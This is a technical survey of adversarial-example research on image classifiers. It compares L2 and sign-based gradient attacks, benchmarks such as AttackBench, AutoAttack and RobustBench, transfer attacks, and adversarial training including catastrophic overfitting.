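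Once r is close to the shortest successful length, the image keeps crossing the class boundary, and r alternately shrinks and grows. One decrease and one increase together multiply r by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so r keeps falling slowly and the search becomes finer. The value of γ is based on the image format. The smallest possible change to an 8-bit image is one level in one pixel value, which has an L2 norm of 1/255. After rounding, a radius just under 1.5/255 is enough to produce this change, and with γ = 0.05, r can fall from 1 to about that size in 100 steps.

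The table compares untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each dataset. The Carlini–Wagner attack ran for up to 10,000 steps at each of nine values of c.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Mean L2 norm | Gradient computations | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 1.396 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.456 | 100 | 1.5 seconds |
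| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 1.424 | 1,000 | 15 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.154 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.150 | 100 | 4.7 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.148 | 1,000 | 48 seconds |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35 hours |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.383 | 100 | 10 minutes |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.362 | 1,000 | 1.6 hours |

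With 100 steps, DDN found perturbations whose L2 norms were within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner attack's on MNIST and smaller on the other two datasets, in a tiny fraction of the time. The Carlini–Wagner attack did much worse when it was also limited to 100 steps. On MNIST, with the hardest target for each image, it succeeded 31.7% of the time with a fixed c, while DDN always succeeded. For these short runs, Rony and colleagues tuned the Carlini–Wagner settings for each dataset but used the same DDN settings throughout.

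On ImageNet, however, DeepFool had a smaller median L2 norm than DDN with 1,000 steps (0.266 against 0.319), although it failed on 1.5% of images. Rounding may explain part of this gap, because Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images at every step but describe no rounding for DeepFool. Rounding affects perturbations this small considerably, since an L2 norm of 0.319 is equivalent to changing about 6,600 of an image's 268,203 pixel values by one level.

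### How researchers rank L2 attacks now

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues gave each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. On CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD tied for first among L2 attacks, with an optimality score of 92.9 out of 100, but APGD took two and a half times as long. The next three attacks scored between 90.8 and 92.2. On ImageNet, DDN came first. Rony helped develop both DDN and AttackBench, although the tie with APGD suggests that this had little effect on the results.

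The Carlini–Wagner attack is not in the top five on either dataset. The limit on passes puts it at a disadvantage because its original settings need tens of thousands of gradients. Speed was also DDN's main advantage in 2018, so the ranking reflects efficiency more than what each attack could find with unlimited time.

Cinà and colleagues also found that nearly all of the best attacks, across all norms, normalise the gradient or use a similar linear projection, so the size of the gradient doesn't determine the length of the step. None of the first-placed attacks uses a fixed step size. Momentum and optimisers such as Adam are less common.

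How well an attack is coded can matter more than which attack is chosen. Foolbox's version of the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, came third among L2 attacks on ImageNet. The version in another library, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, scored only 22.6 on CIFAR-10, the lowest L2 score there, below even the single L2 step.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

To test a defence rather than an attack, most researchers use AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built it from four attacks, and a network gets credit for an image only if all four fail:

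- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD aimed at nine target classes in turn, with a different loss.
- FAB, which looks for the shortest perturbation, also with nine targets.
- Square Attack, a black-box attack that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

The loss in the second attack deals with networks so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 can cause this without changing any label. Croce and Hein therefore divide one difference between logits by another, so the multiplier cancels. In its untargeted form, the loss is

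−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class. On the 43 L∞ networks, this loss lowered average robust accuracy under APGD from 54.0% to 48.5%, a much bigger improvement than APGD's step sizes had brought. On L2 networks, the choice of loss made little difference.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

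*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. Its only L2 leaderboard is for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5. In the model table published with its software, the best L2 robust accuracy is 84.97%, achieved by a 2023 network adversarially trained with diffusion-generated images. The network that Rony and colleagues trained on DDN examples has 66.44%, and an undefended network has 0%. The best figure on the L∞ leaderboard is 73.71%, at a budget of 8/255.

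*VanillaBench*, which uses RobustBench's AutoAttack results, ranks a 2024 network called MeanSparse first for L2, with 87.28% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues list the same network at 84.33%, just below the 2023 network. MeanSparse adds an operation that blocks small variations in a trained network's internal features, which makes gradients less useful to an attacker. On the L∞ leaderboard, a MeanSparse network's robust accuracy fell from 75.28% under AutoAttack to 73.10% when attackers replaced this kind of operation with a smoother approximation during the backward pass. The same weakness probably explains the lower L2 figure.

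In July 2026, *VanillaBench* counted 20 defended networks on RobustBench's L2 leaderboard, none newer than 2024. RobustBench excludes some kinds of defence, including those that use randomness, because they often make gradients harder to follow without making the network much more robust. Newer work on such defences needs a different test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), for example, presents a network with a random initial state and tests it under L2 and L∞ budgets with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over many random draws, so its results are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

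### What a single L2 step can still prove

If a network labels an image correctly and one L2 step changes the label, the network is vulnerable on that image, however crude the attack. The length of the perturbation after clipping and rounding is also an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, so if that length is 0.4, the nearest one is at most 0.4 away.

A failed step sets no lower limit on the distance to the nearest error, because the loss may curve so that the first gradient points away from a nearby error. Even an attack with many steps can miss errors. When Rony and colleagues tested an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an L2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 38.3% under DeepFool but 0.1% under DDN.

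A defence may also hide the network's gradient, as in defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, then removes the division after training. With T = 100, the logits became roughly 100 times as large as in an ordinary network. The probabilities were then so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient usually rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and FGSM found no adversarial examples. An L2 step would have the same problem, since normalising can enlarge a small gradient but can't recover a direction from zeros.

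Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which uses the logits, still succeeded on every image against the distilled network. For random targets on CIFAR-10, the average perturbation norm was 0.60, compared with 0.33 on the ordinary network. Dividing the logits by the distillation temperature T again before computing the gradient did not make FGSM work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Single-step attacks remain useful for quick checks. In AttackBench, the L2 step with a search over ε needed about 20 gradients per image and a tenth of DDN's running time. A single step can also expose mistakes in a test. If it fools a network on images where PGD fails with the same budget, PGD probably has poor settings or a bug. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, runs FGSM alongside PGD and APGD for L∞ budgets, and checks for hidden gradients. For L2 budgets, it uses the Carlini–Wagner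 attack and DeepFool but no single-step attack.

The other main use of the single step is training, because a training run has to keep generating new adversarial examples and each extra step needs another gradient. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still compares FGSM training with methods that take ten steps per example. The single step takes much less computation but risks catastrophic overfitting.

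## Whether dropping the sign helps attacks fool other models, 2017–2026

In a transfer attack, the attacker uses a source network's gradients to fool a different target network. In 2016, Liu and colleagues compared single steps of nearly equal length and found that the L2 step transferred better than the sign step. Most later transfer attacks still take the gradient's sign at every step, though several groups have tried to replace it since 2021.

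### Why the sign might matter

The attacker knows the source model's input gradient, g, but not the target's gradient at the same image, h. A small step δ raises the target's loss by about h·δ, so which step is better depends on what the attacker can infer about h from g.

For the earlier source gradient (3, −1, 1, −1), with both steps 0.2 long, which step works better depends on the target's gradient. If the target's gradient is (3, 1, −1, 1), the networks agree only on the sign of the first pixel, where both gradients are largest. The L2 step raises the target's loss by 0.35, but the sign step doesn't raise it at all, because its changes to the other three pixels cancel the gain from the first. If the target's gradient is (1, −1, 1, −1), the networks agree on every sign, but the L2 step changes the first pixel most even though the target is equally sensitive to all four. The sign step then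 raises the loss by 0.4 and the L2 step by 0.35.

The argument against using the sign, which Rozsa and colleagues made in 2016, is that it puts much of the perturbation into pixels that barely matter.

The argument for taking the sign is that the largest derivatives may reflect quirks of the source model. *Season* (2026) describes the gradients of convolutional networks as dominated by fine texture. A perturbation proportional to such a gradient might have little effect on a target model that relies less on texture, whereas the sign step spreads the change over the whole image.

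If the attack has an L∞ budget and takes one full step, using the sign is better in both cases under the linear approximation, provided that each sign in g is more likely right than wrong for the target. In a many-step attack, individual steps can move some pixels further than others, because the budget limits only the total change to each pixel.

### Momentum attacks with an L2 budget

Dong and colleagues tested both kinds of budget in 2017. Their attack keeps a running sum m of past gradients, which makes successive steps more consistent:

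m ← μ · m + g / ‖g‖₁

x ← x + α · m / ‖m‖₂ (L2 version)

x ← x + α · sign(m) (L∞ version)

With μ set to 1, m is the sum of all the gradients so far, each divided by its L1 norm. The step length α is the budget divided by the number of steps.

The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet images that all seven networks classified correctly. Four were ordinary networks, namely Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. The other three had undergone ensemble adversarial training, which adds images attacked with other networks' gradients to the training data. The perturbation limits were the matched pair described earlier, 16 levels for L∞ and 16√d for L2. The table shows untargeted success rates averaged over the four ordinary networks used as sources for the attacks.

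| Attack | Budget | Source network | Other ordinary networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | L∞ | 65.4% | 28.6% | 10.6% |
| One step | L2 | 68.7% | 42.5% | 33.3% |
| Ten steps | L∞ | 99.5% | 24.2% | 7.0% |
| Ten steps | L2 | 99.8% | 42.3% | 21.9% |
| Ten steps with momentum | L∞ | 99.5% | 52.4% | 17.0% |
| Ten steps with momentum | L2 | 99.8% | 68.5% | 50.7% |

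The L2 version transferred better for every attack and every pair of networks. It also transferred better when Dong and colleagues computed the gradient through six networks at once, took 20 steps, and held out one of the adversarially trained networks as the target. Both versions of the momentum attack fooled the group of six on more than 99% of images, but on the held-out network the L∞ version succeeded on 23–40% of images and the L2 version on 56–67%.

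The targeted attacks used triple the budgets, 48 in L∞ and 48√d in L2. The momentum attack produced the target label on a held-out ordinary network for 15% of images with the L∞ budget and 20% with the L2 one. Neither version exceeded 2% on the adversarially trained networks.

The single-step attacks use the same L2 length for both directions, at least before clipping to the valid range, and their results agree with those of Liu and colleagues. But if the gradient's entries were Gaussian, an L2 step of length 16√d would change about a third of the pixel values by more than 16 levels, and a few by more than 70. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the raw gradient would still transfer better if no pixel value could change by more than 16 levels.

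The ten-step results are harder to interpret because successive steps can partly cancel. Each step has the same length in both versions, but the final perturbations may differ in length, and Dong and colleagues do not report those lengths. They suggest that momentum may help attacks transfer partly because more consistent steps produce a perturbation with a larger L2 norm.

*Generating Adversarial Perturbation with Root Mean Square Gradient* (Xiao, Pun and Zhou, 2019) reports that its attack's transfer rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 rose from 29% with an L∞ budget of 10 to 60% with an L2 budget of 1,500. The average change per pixel value on Inception v3 also more than doubled, from 0.012 to 0.027, so larger perturbations may explain some of the increase.

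### The fast gradient non-sign method

To isolate the effect of direction, an attacker can keep the L∞ budget and replace only the sign. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, did this in two ways. The first, FGNM-N, gives the raw gradient the same L2 length as a sign step:

δ = α · √d · g / ‖g‖₂

This is the L2 fast gradient step of length α√d. After each step, the attack clips every pixel's total change to the L∞ budget.

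The second version, FGNM-K, chooses the scale by ranking the derivatives:

δ = α · g / |g|₍K₎

Here |g|₍K₎ is the K-th smallest absolute derivative. The pixel with that derivative moves by exactly α, and pixels with larger derivatives move further, up to the clipping limit. A smaller K makes the step longer.

The test used 1,000 images from a 2017 attack competition, with a budget of 16 levels and ten steps of 1.6 levels each. The table shows untargeted success rates averaged over four source networks, each tested against the four other ordinary networks. It also shows the average L2 length of the perturbations and their cosine similarity to the source network's gradient.

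| Step | Momentum | Success on other networks | L2 length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | No | 27.7% | 20.8 | 0.61 |
| FGNM-N | No | 37.5% | 18.7 | 0.98 |
| FGNM-K | No | 46.5% | 36.3 | 0.91 |
| Sign | Yes | 56.6% | 46.9 | 0.64 |
| FGNM-N | Yes | 55.4% | 35.7 | 0.82 |
| FGNM-K | Yes | 60.0% | 50.2 | 0.59 |

The best evidence that direction matters comes from FGNM-N without momentum. Its perturbations were 10% shorter than the sign attack's, so extra length can't explain why its success rate was ten percentage points higher.

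Perturbation length could explain much of FGNM-K's further gain of nine points, because its perturbations were almost twice as long as FGNM-N's. The L∞ budget easily allows perturbations this long. The lengths in the table are consistent with pixel values between −1 and 1, and on that scale the longest perturbation within the budget has a length of 65. The plain sign attack used only about a third of that, because a pixel that moves up in one step and down in the next ends up close to where it started.

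Momentum removes most of this cancellation, so dropping the sign loses most of its advantage. FGNM-N with momentum did slightly worse than the sign attack on ordinary networks, although its perturbations were 24% shorter. FGNM-K did 3.4 points better, but its perturbations were 7% longer and no better aligned with the gradient, so the extra length is the likelier reason for the improvement.

Cheng and colleagues attribute FGNM-N's poor result with momentum to clipping, which shortens the perturbation and changes its direction. By the tenth step, clipping affected 15% of FGNM-N's pixel changes with momentum, compared with 0.8% without it.

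On adversarially trained targets, FGNM-N had a higher average success rate than the sign attack, both without momentum (19.0% against 10.5%) and with it (25.2% against 21.8%). FGNM-K did about as well as FGNM-N on these targets. Cheng and colleagues set K to 200,000 for them and 120,000 for ordinary targets, out of 268,203 pixel values. If the gradient's entries had a Laplace distribution, K = 200,000 would give steps about as long as FGNM-N's before clipping, and K = 120,000 would give steps 2.4 times as long. FGNM-K clearly beat FGNM-N only on ordinary targets, where its steps were probably much longer.

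FGNM-K also benefited from tuning. Using Inception v3 as the source, Cheng and colleagues chose K by comparing success rates on the same target networks they used in the main tests. An attacker without access to the target could not tune K this way.

### The staircase sign method

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Staircase Sign Method for Boosting Adversarial Attacks*, keep the sign but give each pixel a weight based on the rank of its derivative. They sort the absolute derivatives into K groups of equal size, numbered from k = 0 for the smallest to K − 1 for the largest, and use

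δᵢ = α · sign(gᵢ) · (2k + 1) / K

With K = 2, the half of the pixels with the smaller derivatives moves by 0.5α and the other half by 1.5α. Zhang and colleagues used K = 64, so the weights run from about 0.02 to 1.98, with an average of 1. The weights depend only on how the derivatives rank by size, so no pixel moves by more than 2α in one step, however large its derivative.

At the first step, the staircase attack's average cosine with the source's gradient was 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the sign attack. Zhang and colleagues did not want to raise it to 1, because an attack that follows the source too closely can overfit to it. The staircase steps' cosine with the target's gradient was also higher than the sign steps', by 38% on average. This is direct evidence that the sizes of the source's derivatives contain some information about the target's gradient.

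The untargeted tests again used ten steps and a budget of 16 levels. Averaged over four sources, success on the other eight networks rose from 24.1% to 33.2% without momentum, but only from 45.0% to 46.8% with it. For targeted attacks, Zhang and colleagues took 20 steps using the gradient of three networks and tested the result on a fourth. The gain depended heavily on the rest of the attack:

| Targeted attack | Sign | Staircase |
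|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| With momentum | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| With random resizing of the image before each gradient | 10.5% | 21.4% |

Zhang and colleagues state that the method keeps the size of the perturbation, but it keeps only the average absolute change. The mean of the squared weights is about 4/3, so before clipping, each staircase step is about 15% longer in L2 than a sign step. By the linear approximation, the better direction raises the gain on the source model by 31%, and the extra length raises it by another 15%. Zhang and colleagues don't report L2 lengths or compare their method with a sign attack that takes 15% longer steps.

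### Rescaled and averaged gradients

Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, use a smooth function instead of a staircase. They take the logarithm of each absolute derivative, subtract the mean over the image and divide by the standard deviation, which gives zᵢ. The step is

δᵢ = α · c · sign(gᵢ) / (1 + exp(−zᵢ))

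where c is usually 2, so each weight lies between 0 and 2. For a gradient of (0.8, 10⁻⁸), the weights are 1.46 and 0.54. They would be the same for (0.8, 0.4), since with only two pixels the standardised logarithms are always 1 and −1. The method therefore preserves the order of the derivatives but greatly compresses the differences between them.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2022) published the first version of the paper under the same title, but with a formula that omits the sign and gives the smallest derivatives the largest weights. That formula is probably a misprint, since the success rates in the two versions are close.

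The full attack also averages 13 gradients at each step, one at the current image and 12 at nearby points, each reached by a random move from the previous one. With momentum added, images made on Inception v3 had an 82.0% success rate against Inception v4, compared with 44.3% for the momentum sign attack. But the momentum sign attack computes only one gradient per step.

Han and colleagues also tested the two changes separately, without momentum. These are average success rates on other ordinary networks, with ten steps and a budget of 16 levels:

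| Step | One gradient | Averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 23.8% | 48.9% |
| Rescaled | 32.5% | 63.0% |

Averaging alone added 25 points and rescaling alone added nine. Rescaling added 14 points on top of averaging, perhaps because small derivatives are less noisy after averaging. But in the 2022 version, rescaling added only about two points when the attack also used momentum and three kinds of image transformation.

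Here too, the rescaled steps are longer than sign steps. With c = 2, their L2 length would be about 8% greater if the standardised logarithms followed a Gaussian distribution. Han and colleagues do not report lengths, but they tested values of c that make the steps much longer, using an attack with momentum and image transformations.

| Step | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
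| Sign | 81.9% | 65.6% |
| Staircase | 84.3% | 69.7% |
| Rescaled, c = 2 | 84.4% | 68.9% |
| Rescaled, c = 5 | 85.8% | 57.6% |

Raising c from 2 to 5 makes every step 2.5 times as long before clipping. This made the attack slightly stronger against ordinary networks but 11 points weaker against adversarially trained ones. Han and colleagues suggest that clipping affects more pixels when c is large. The gains at c = 2 against adversarially trained networks therefore probably come more from the direction of the steps than from their length.

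### What newer work adds

The sign is still the standard choice. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) calls sign-based methods the dominant approach to transfer attacks, and *Season* presents the sign of the momentum as the usual update. But alternatives are now an established category. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) has a section on criticism of the sign function that includes Raw Gradient Descent, which removes the sign entirely and projects the image back into the budget. The review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) lists the rescaling method and an attack that replaces the sign with the smoother tanh function.

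Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, are a harder test because the source is often a convolutional network with a very different design. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, attacked both kinds of network from ResNet-34, with ten steps and an L∞ budget of 8/255. Their method, AdaMI, divides each pixel's momentum by a running estimate of its own typical size:

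v ← β · v + (1 − β) · m²

x ← x + α · m / √v

The attack applies the operations pixel by pixel, then projects the image back into the budget. With β = 0, the step is α · sign(m).

AdaMI raised the average success rate on three convolutional networks from 43.3% to 46.4%, and on four vision transformers from 18.7% to 19.9%. The improvement on transformers was also small for stronger attacks. For NCS, one of the best, the success rate rose from 49.5% to 52.2% on Swin-T and from 35.5% to 36.5% on ViT-S.

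These gains provide little evidence about the raw gradient, because AdaMI does not preserve the differences between pixels. If a pixel's momentum stays at a constant size, v settles at m² and the pixel moves by α, however small its derivative is. AdaMI mainly changes how each pixel's step varies over time. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much the statistics of a set of images have changed from the originals, also rose from 30.3 to 34.6, so larger perturbations may account for some of the improvement.

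Tao and colleagues also object to the sign on theoretical grounds. Sign steps can fail to converge even on simple convex problems, whereas they prove that AdaMI converges when the loss is concave, the easy case for maximisation. A deep network's loss is not concave in general, but they argue that it may be close to concave within a small perturbation budget. *The Power of Decaying Steps* blames a similar problem on the constant step size, which can make sign attacks overshoot or oscillate. It keeps the sign and shrinks the steps, so some of the trouble with sign attacks may be unrelated to losing the relative sizes of the gradient's components.

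However, an attack can't avoid the effect of the sign just by taking smaller steps. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which studies attacks on AI models that process both images and text, derives a condition for when an improvement in the raw gradient survives taking signs. The improvement must outweigh both the change in direction that the sign causes and the curvature of the loss. Curvature matters less as the steps shrink, but the effect of the sign can shrink only in proportion to the improvement, so the balance between those two may stay the same.

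A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no comparison of raw-gradient and sign steps of equal L2 length on vision transformers. Cheng and colleagues' test of FGNM-N is still the closest to a controlled experiment, but it used only convolutional networks.

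## Training classifiers on L2 and sign examples, 2014–2026

Adversarial training uses a network's current weights to attack images, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly. The choice between a sign step and an L2 step therefore affects what the network learns.

### Early experiments on MNIST

For logistic regression, the effect of each step has an exact formula. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that training on FGSM examples amounts to minimising

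log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

For a linear classifier with weights w, a sign step of size ε changes w·x by ε‖w‖₁, and an L2 step changes it by ε‖w‖₂. Training on L2 examples therefore replaces ‖w‖₁ with ‖w‖₂ in the loss. Both versions penalise large weights, and the penalty fades once the model classifies an image confidently. At the same ε, the sign version's penalty is much larger, since ‖w‖₁ can be up to 28 times as large as ‖w‖₂ on MNIST.

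Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network on MNIST, giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and on FGSM images. Its error rate on clean test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size per pixel lowered it only to 86.2%.

These updates treat the attacked image as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the attack. The sign function prevents training from accounting for that change. Scaled gradients allow it, but Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on examples made with them regularised the network much less, and guessed that such examples are easier to classify correctly. Another possible explanation is that the scaled steps were shorter, but the paper reports neither their lengths nor the resulting error rates.

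### ImageNet training in 2016

Kurakin and colleagues compared several one-step attacks for training Inception v3 on ImageNet. They replaced half of each batch with attacked images and drew a new ε for each one, between 0 and 16 on the 0–255 scale. The table shows the accuracy of the trained networks. "Least likely" means a sign step towards the label to which the network gives the lowest probability.

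| Training examples | Test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | FGSM | 76.4% | 43.2% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Least likely | FGSM | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| "Fast grad. L2" | Least likely | 76.8% | 44.0% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| "Fast grad. L∞" | Least likely | 75.6% | 52.2% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
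| None, longer training | Least likely | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Least likely, longer training | Least likely | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 73.9% |

The label leaking described earlier inflates the results of FGSM training, which look far better than those of L2 training. Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network classifies the attacked image correctly when the attack uses the true label but incorrectly when it doesn't. Label leaking disappears if the attack takes many steps or never uses the true label.

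The last four rows allow a fairer comparison because they share a test attack that doesn't use the true label. Compared with no adversarial training, L2 training raised accuracy by 13 points at ε = 2 but lowered it by seven at ε = 16. Training on the least-likely sign step kept accuracy above 73% throughout, but that network still had an advantage because it had trained longer and on the same attack used in the test.

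The length of the L2 step is a bigger problem. Kurakin and colleagues state ε in pixel levels, but their formula multiplies the normalised gradient by ε without a factor of √d. If the formula is taken literally, an L2 step with ε = 16 changes a typical pixel value in a 299 × 299 image by 0.03 levels, and a sign step with the same ε is 518 times as long. The resulting L2 examples would be almost identical to the clean images.

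The results fit the literal reading of the formula fairly well. The L2-trained network was exactly as accurate on clean images as the network without adversarial training. "Fast grad. L∞" follows the same direction but scales the largest pixel change to ε, which would make the step about a hundred times longer if the gradient's entries were Gaussian. Training on those examples reduced clean accuracy more and gave better protection. The code could still differ from the formula, so the scaling remains uncertain. If the literal reading is right, the L2 row is weak evidence about L2 training at a useful budget.

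The "fast grad. L∞" result doesn't depend on this question, and it was also weak at large ε, perhaps because most pixels still move much less than in a sign step.

None of this training helped much against many-step attacks. The network trained on least-likely sign steps classified 73.9% of images correctly under the one-step version at ε = 16, but only 1.5% under the many-step version.

### Catastrophic overfitting

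Researchers later found that a classifier trained on one-step attacks can gain resistance to many-step attacks early in training and then lose it. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) credits Wong, Rice and Kolter with discovering this "catastrophic overfitting" while studying fast FGSM training. In one of the paper's own runs on CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, accuracy under PGD, the standard many-step attack, fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have seen a sudden improvement.

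The loss had become strongly curved around each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within the perturbation budget, and found that it dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The FGSM step then no longer pointed towards the perturbations that fool the network, so training on FGSM examples no longer made the network resistant to them.

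Even a network with a single layer of four filters collapsed after one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and colleagues had reduced the problem by starting FGSM from a random point, and suggested that this helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested that idea by training on PGD perturbations pushed to the corners of the L∞ ball, where FGSM perturbations also lie. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety wasn't essential.

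They argued that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. With the recommended settings, it reduces the average L2 length from √d · 8/255 to about √d · 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 worked about as well, reaching 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with the full 8/255 step. They stopped training before the collapse in all three cases.

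In another test, they set some entries of an FGSM perturbation to zero, which reduced its L2 norm but kept its L∞ norm at ε. The error of the linear approximation, which predicts the loss from one gradient, depended heavily on the L2 norm. The L2 norm of a step therefore affects the accuracy of this approximation even when the budget is in L∞.

Perturbation length can't fully explain the collapse. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) point out in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* that a later method, N-FGSM, prevents the collapse while using larger perturbations. N-FGSM adds stronger noise and doesn't clip the result back to the budget.

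The collapse also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it as overfitting to a weak attack and reproduces it with one step of DeepFool. *Mind the box* (2021) reports the same collapse in training with an L1 budget and ten attack steps per example. The attack changed only 1% of the pixel values at each step, and the network learned to resist it but failed completely against a stronger L1 attack. Changing 5% at each step prevented this.

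### Choosing a norm between L2 and L∞

Mehouachi and Jabari started from the observation that one-step training collapsed under an L∞ budget but not under an L2 budget. When they trained a large CIFAR-10 network with sign steps of 8/255, its accuracy under a 50-step attack collapsed, but when they used L2 steps of length 32/255, its accuracy under L2 attacks of the same length stayed stable.

Their theory treats the worst perturbation as a fixed point. They assume that the loss is convex near the image, which their plots suggest is roughly true after a few epochs. A convex function reaches its maximum on the boundary of the budget, and for an L2 budget the gradient at that maximum must point in the same direction as the perturbation itself. The best perturbation δ* therefore satisfies

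δ* = ε · ∇J(x + δ*) / ‖∇J(x + δ*)‖₂

To solve this, the attacker can start with δ = 0, compute the right-hand side, insert the result as the new δ, and repeat. The first round gives exactly the L2 fast gradient step. Later rounds correct it using the gradient at the attacked image. Mehouachi and Jabari prove that the process converges if

K = 2ε · ‖H‖ / ‖g‖₂ < 1

where ‖H‖ is the largest curvature of the loss within the budget. A small K means that the first step is already close to the answer. If the gradient at the end of the first step points the same way as at the start, one round is enough. This explains why GradAlign, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, helps. It penalises changes in the gradient's direction within the budget, but makes training about three times slower.

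K grows with ε, so this theory gives no reason to expect L2 training to stay safe at every budget.

The same argument holds for other norms, with the general Lp step in place of the L2 step. Mehouachi and Jabari trained networks with several fixed values of p. Training was stable at p = 2 and p = 4, but accuracy under L∞ attacks of 8/255 was only 20–40%. Higher values of p gave more resistance until the collapse, which occurred at about p = 16–32 on CIFAR-10 and from p = 16 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy under L2 attacks hardly depended on p.

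They blame the collapse on concentrated gradients. When a few pixels carry most of the gradient, the sign step points in a very different direction from the L2 step. The participation ratio, their estimate of how many pixels matter, dropped sharply as the collapse began. Their method therefore chooses p for each image so that the step makes a slightly smaller angle with the L2 step than a full sign step would.

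To do this cheaply, they approximate the cosine of the angle between the Lp step and the L2 step as

cos θₚ ≈ cos θ · (1 + (q − 1) · ΔH)

where θ is the angle between the L2 and sign steps, and q = p/(p − 1). The entropy gap ΔH measures how unevenly the gradient is spread. With ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁, it is

ΔH = Σ ρᵢ log ρᵢ − (1/d) · Σ log ρᵢ

which is zero if all derivatives have the same size. To reduce the angle by a fraction β, the method needs

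q = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1) / ΔH

For the four-pixel gradient (3, −1, 1, −1), θ is 30° and ΔH is 0.275. With β = 0.1, the target angle is 27°, which gives q = 1.105 and p of about 10.5. The first pixel then moves 12% further than the others, whereas the L2 step would move it three times as far as the others. With β = 0.01, p is about 92 and the first pixel moves 1% further. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend values of β from 0.01 to 0.1, so their method is much closer to FGSM than to the L2 method.

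The rule may also respond less to concentration than its description suggests. With β = 0.1, a gradient with Gaussian entries gives p of about 16, and a more concentrated one with Laplace entries gives about 14. The entropy gap is larger in the Laplace case, which offsets most of the effect of the wider angle. But Mehouachi and Jabari saw the entropy gap shrink near a collapse, which would lower p further.

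Their ImageNet test fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with β = 0.1. It gave these accuracies under a 50-step attack with ten restarts:

| Training step | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| FGSM with random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
| Adaptive Lp | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

The first three rows come from an earlier paper, so small differences between them and the last row could come from other training details. FGSM training doesn't always collapse at 6/255. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ImageNet runs at that budget, plain FGSM training didn't collapse, although training with a random start did after three epochs.

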